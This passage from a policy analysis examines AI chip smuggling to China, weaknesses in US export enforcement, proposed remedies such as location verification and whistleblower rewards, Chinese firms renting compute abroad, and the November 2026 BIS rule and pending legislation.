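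One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a separate case, with three arrests in March 2026 over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. The buyers allegedly certified that the equipment was not going to China.

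Nvidia has long played down the problem. The Taipei Times (2025) recalled in July that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in general remarks that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. The company has also said that it insists on compliance from its partners and that illicit trade burdens its business. Sun's plea makes Huang's statement hard to maintain. Even in 2025, his statement offered little reassurance, because Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers, whose customers may resell them several times.

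### Why enforcement falls short

BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, out of a budget of roughly $191 million. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases that year. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. It reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit what BIS officers can investigate in China, where selling the chips is not a crime.

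BIS depends on exporters to screen their customers, but exporters have little reason to look closely because only wilful violations are crimes. BIS can impose civil fines without proving that an exporter knew of a violation, but has reportedly been reluctant to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to treat companies that ignore clear warning signs as knowing violators.

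Exporters have some reason to cooperate. Grunewald and Fist point out that rampant smuggling could lead BIS to extend the ban to the countries that chips pass through, and Nvidia might then lose some of its foreign markets. Governments in the region have also begun to act. Singapore arrested three men in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million, and Malaysia now requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

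### The proposed remedies

Grunewald and Fist recommended that Nvidia and its distributors verify customers' addresses, forbid resale by contract and audit the firms they supply. Nvidia could press server makers to adopt these measures by refusing to sell to any that declined. But most smuggling probably happens after a distributor has sold the chips, and the Malaysian case shows how a buyer can prepare for an inspection.

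They also proposed that owners notify BIS when chips move or change hands abroad. Anyone transferring more than 100 controlled chips over three months would have to report the serial numbers and the new owner's address. BIS could create this requirement under its existing powers. A smuggler would not report the final journey, but investigators would know who last reported having the chips. However, a seller moving 17 chips a month, the lowest rate in the authors' model, would transfer only 51 in three months and never have to report.

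Location verification would check where a chip is without relying on its owner's honesty. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

The delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Indirect cables and slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer, because physics limits how fast the signal can travel. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be on Hainan, the Chinese island nearly 2,000 kilometres to the north. A 10-millisecond limit would be useless in Hanoi, which is much less than 1,000 kilometres from China, so chips there would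 need a nearby server and a stricter limit.

The method also requires each chip to prove its identity, for example with a secret key stored in its hardware. Otherwise another machine near the server could answer for it. Grunewald and Fist argue that designers could add the feature through a software update and that it would not have to reveal anything else about the chip's use. Still, a foreign buyer might distrust software that reports to an American company. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, which would keep working in China. BIS would learn that the chip was missing and who had bought it, but would not get it back.

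The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on restricted chips within six months. Exporters would have to tell BIS when a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern. Grunewald and Fist suggested that BIS could start without Congress by making regular proof of location a condition of export licences.

Better intelligence would help BIS decide where to look. BIS currently works with the intelligence agencies mainly to vet licence applications, which smugglers do not submit. The authors wanted a joint team to map smuggling networks and warn of shipments before they left.

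Rewards for whistleblowers may be the most promising of the cheaper measures, because large-scale smuggling requires the help or silence of many employees. Grunewald and Fist's model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. It had paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in the Senate in April 2025, would create a similar programme for export violations, funded from fines. Grunewald and Fist would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. They wanted both schemes open to foreigners, since most violations probably happen abroad.

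Grunewald and Fist's last recommendation was more funding for BIS. The White House had requested $313 million for the bureau in the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of 64 percent. They calculated that fines on just 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase, which implies a fine of about $58,000 a chip. BIS could plausibly collect that from an American server maker, but it would have more trouble collecting it from a Malaysian shell company that has been dissolved.

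### Smuggling compared with legal sales

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, an IFP paper by Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), models the effects of legal sales and so gives an indirect estimate of what perfect enforcement would achieve. It estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. The higher figure assumes that American developers make full use of Blackwell chips' ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips lack.

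Unrestricted sales of the H200 would reduce the advantage to between 1.3 and 4.0 times if developers kept to 8-bit numbers, and to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if they used 4-bit numbers at scale. The researchers merged the two cases in their summary into one range of 1.2 to 6.7. They did not explain the 1.2, so 1.3 is the safer lower bound, though either figure would mean near parity.

Their smuggling assumption comes from IFP's earlier report on Blackwell sales. That report started from Grunewald and Fist's figure of 140,000 smuggled chips, assumed they were all H100s and calculated that they were 4 percent of American AI chip production in 2024. Applying the same share to 2026 gives the equivalent of 276,000 B300s, more than the 167,000 that IFP expected China to produce itself. On that assumption, smuggling alone would cut the American advantage from 31 times to between 11 and 12 times.

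The 4 percent is probably somewhat high for 2024, because about a third of the smuggled chips in Grunewald and Fist's model were older A100s. Correcting for that would bring the share to about 3 percent and the American advantage to about 14 times. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is about 3.5 percent of IFP's estimate of American production that year, although the two organisations convert Blackwells into H100s differently.

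Legal sales would matter considerably more than smuggling. In IFP's most cautious scenario for the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia had planned for China, Chinese companies would buy 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output. These purchases would equal about 1.1 million B300s, four times the smuggled amount, and leave the United States with a 4.0-fold advantage. President Trump declined to allow B30A sales, and the rule that now permits H200 sales caps their volume, so the scenarios of unrestricted sales of either chip do not describe current policy.

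## Does renting chips abroad count as a leak?

When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it sends its data and training program to the data centre and downloads the finished model. The chips never enter China, so the arrangement was arguably lawful until November 2026, as long as the chips' owner had no Chinese parent company.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a case that the Wall Street Journal uncovered in November 2025. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that could not have bought Blackwell chips for its own offices, was using about 2,300 of them in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science.

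### Why renting was legal

Export law developed to control goods, software and technical knowledge that move from one place to another. In January 2009, BIS advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. BIS also did not count it as an export when a foreigner used a program on an American server but could not download it.

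BIS could control foreign data centres indirectly, by attaching conditions to export licences about who may use the chips. Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had not historically used this power. It had begun to use it in one setting. According to the Federal Register, the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China requires the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. But BIS can only set such conditions where a licence is required, and a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent did not need one before November.

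Data centres in the United States are harder for BIS to regulate, because Nvidia isn't exporting chips when it sells them to an American company for use in America, even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign firm. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but there is much less information about it. They seem to prefer renting in other countries, most likely because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

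### What Allen and IFP's researchers said about the cloud

Neither group made renting central to its account of the leaks. In his October 2022 paper for CSIS, Allen suggested that data centres abroad could be a source of surplus chips for China, and his April 2023 testimony also concerned the movement of physical chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, on the measures of December 2024, again describes the policy's first aim as restricting access to the chips themselves.

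By March 2025 Allen was judging the controls by whether they stopped smuggling and whether they stopped Huawei from becoming a viable alternative to Nvidia. He mentioned rented capacity only in passing. The controls would still pass both tests if a Chinese company rented 100,000 chips in Malaysia.

Two of his colleagues, William Reinsch and Margot Putnam, had taken up the question when the controls were still new. In CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, they discussed iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice recognition company that the United States blacklisted in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. iFlytek could not buy A100s, but the Financial Times had reported that it was renting them.

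Reinsch and Putnam set out four options. The government could wait and see whether the problem grew, require cloud providers to get licences for some or all of their customers, ban Chinese access to controlled chips within US jurisdiction only, or require licences for particular uses, such as facial recognition. They thought licensing by customer was the most practical because BIS already kept lists of restricted companies, though they expected companies to keep changing their names to stay off the lists. These were their own views, not necessarily Allen's.

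Grunewald and Fist's 2025 paper treats cloud companies mainly as fronts for smuggling. Their count excludes any chips that such a company keeps in its data centre, even if Chinese customers rent all of them. The main text of IFP's report on H200 sales instead treats the cloud as a market that American providers could lose.

The omission is easy to defend in a paper about smuggling, which is a crime. It is a bigger weakness in Allen's work, because he was assessing whether the controls limited China's compute. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a 2026 brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urges Congress to give BIS clear authority over cloud compute. Grunewald worked at IAPS when he wrote the smuggling paper, but the brief is the institute's recommendation and does not show that he or Fist changed his mind.

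### Is a rented chip less dangerous?

One reason to worry less about renting is that access can be cut off. A cloud provider can close an account, and the United States can put pressure on the provider, but it cannot switch off a server in China. Tan points out that if the United States cuts off access now, it cannot threaten to do so in a later crisis, and China will have more reason to build its own chips.

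Renting could also let American intelligence agencies watch what Chinese developers are doing. Cloud providers can technically monitor their customers' work, though they generally say they don't. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad. This argument is much stronger for American cloud providers than for Malaysian ones, which Chinese companies would rather use.

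Keeping the chips outside China rules out some uses, since an autonomous weapon can't depend on a data centre in another country. But Tan judges that the cloud is more than enough for training leading models and analysing intelligence.

Renting is hard to treat as harmless mainly because the customer keeps the model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which its owner can copy to China and run on Huawei chips. Closing the account would then stop only future training. BIS seems to have recognised this problem in its H200 policy. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must verify restrictions on remote users, including limits on transferring model weights. The case for tolerating rentals is stronger for inference than for training, because a company that rents chips only to run a finished model for its customers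 is hurt as soon as it loses access.

A Chinese customer can also hide behind a shell company, as a smuggler does, and cloud providers have had little duty to check for one. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. The bill would allow providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said that American companies needed "legal clarity" to report misuse, which suggests that some were unsure whether they could.

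Some observers reject the idea that renting was a loophole. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the Malaysian route was largely a system that the US government had chosen, and for good reasons. Tan suggests those reasons may have been to keep business for American companies, keep watch on Chinese developers and keep a threat in reserve. This is a fair reply to critics who blame BIS for failing to enforce the law. But Chinese developers still obtained the same amount of compute, and the stated aim in 2022 was as large a lead as possible.

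### How much compute do Chinese firms rent?

The best-documented cases involve China's largest technology companies. Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to Tan. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. In November 2026 a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Parekh summarises, found that large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of compute for leading Chinese AI companies.

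A B200 scores about 36,000 on BIS's measure of processing performance, just over twice an H100's score. By that measure, INF Tech's chips equal roughly 5,000 H100s and Tencent's about 34,000. Tan uses the INF Tech case to question how serious a problem any single renter poses, since 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. He also cites Tencent's deal, however, which is more than six times as large.

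A May 2026 estimate put the compute potentially accessible to Chinese companies at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. IAPS attributes the lower figure to a post on The Substrate, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and calculates that this amount would increase China's access to advanced AI compute by about 60 percent. The brief's main text presents this amount as the minimum China is reportedly using, but the endnote only describes what would follow if China used that much.

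Reaching 670,000 would take about 20 deals the size of Tencent's. That seems possible, because Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's planned capacity on contracts of five to seven years. The 60 percent increase is less certain because it implies that China had only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2 million at the end of 2025, which would make the increase about a third.

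Even the lower figure, equivalent to roughly 268,000 B300s, would make renting about as important as smuggling, which IFP assumed would bring in the equivalent of 276,000 in 2026. In IFP's model, smuggling reduces the American advantage in new compute to between 11 and 12 times. Adding 268,000 B300s to China's side would reduce it to about 7 times. This estimate is rough because IFP counted chips made in a single year, and Chinese companies may be renting older ones.

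The upper figure of 9 million needs more care because it measures what Chinese companies might be able to rent, and most of that capacity presumably serves other customers. It equals more than half of the new compute that IFP forecast for the United States in 2026, counting one B300 as 2.5 H100s. If Chinese companies were using that much, they would be unlikely to complain of a shortage.

There are two other reasons not to add it to the number of smuggled chips. A smuggled chip is available all year, while renting 10,000 chips for three months provides as much compute as owning 2,500 for a year. The two counts may also include the same chips. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that accounts for many of the chips in Epoch AI's list of suspected diversions, also rents out chips in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect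 access* (2026). Some of its missing chips may be in China and others in a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer, so an estimate based on Megaspeed's imports could count the same chip as both smuggled and rented.

### What the November rule changes

The Commerce Department had been preparing a rule for some months. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said the industry might see it as early as September. BIS released it in mid-November. As recently as May, BIS had reassured bona fide data centre operators that they would not have to stop activities that complied with its regulations.

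The new rule controls chips according to their use, without declaring that renting computing time is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre providing large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. This let BIS act without a new law. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without overturning it entirely.

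The threshold is low compared with the known deals. About 333 B200s serving Chinese customers would reach it. INF Tech's arrangement was about seven times that size, and Tencent's was 45 times. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also applies to American chips inside foreign-made servers and to later transfers by people who had no part in the original sale.

A provider might try to stay below the threshold by spreading Chinese customers across many sites. To limit this, the rule adds together linked data centres, which share resources and balance work between them. Training a single model across several sites would normally require such links, so a developer would struggle to replace Tencent's 15,000 chips with 45 small clusters. Running finished models is easier to divide, because each site can serve different users.

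Enforcement is harder where the chips are already in place, because there may be no new transfer for BIS to license. Data centres above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, and those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". An operator that expects to buy more Nvidia chips will take that seriously, but one that has all it needs may not, particularly if it doubts that a court would uphold BIS's view of past arrangements.

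BIS can also put pressure on governments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

The market reacted quickly. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), by December 4 Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro had told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans. These reports cover the first few weeks, and BIS may still grant licences or soften the rule after public comments close in January.

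### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a revised bill in April 2025, and the House approved it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Act would not itself ban any rental. BIS would first have to write regulations, and could then penalise providers that broke them, including those operating in the United States.

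The two chambers disagree about how much to cover. The Senate version applies to providers that rent out basic computing infrastructure, where customers install and run their own software. IAPS objects that a Chinese developer could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider maintains the machines and the customer supplies the data, and it recommends covering both kinds of service. The House version appears broad enough to include finished software delivered over the internet, which could give BIS power over access to American AI models as well as chips.

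Either version would rely on know-your-customer checks by cloud providers. A provider would have to find out who controls a customer, whether the customer is on a restricted list and who will use the chips. Tan expects evasion through shell companies, software that disguises a user's location and training runs spread across several providers. But a provider knows how many chips each customer rents, because it bills for them. A shell company can hide its owner's name more easily than it can hide that it is renting 10,000 chips, so Tan's suggestion to audit customers who exceed a certain amount of compute looks more promising than screening names alone.

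The checks would cost money, and providers would have to do most of the work because BIS already struggles to police hardware. Some foreign data centres might respond by choosing Chinese chips, but that risk is limited for now because China has few AI chips to export. Retaliation is a more immediate concern. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, and both sides then suspended their measures for a year.

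On December 4, Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act as upcoming legislation. They also noted that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule does not seem to prevent this, because chips that stay in America are not exported. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips in the United States instead.
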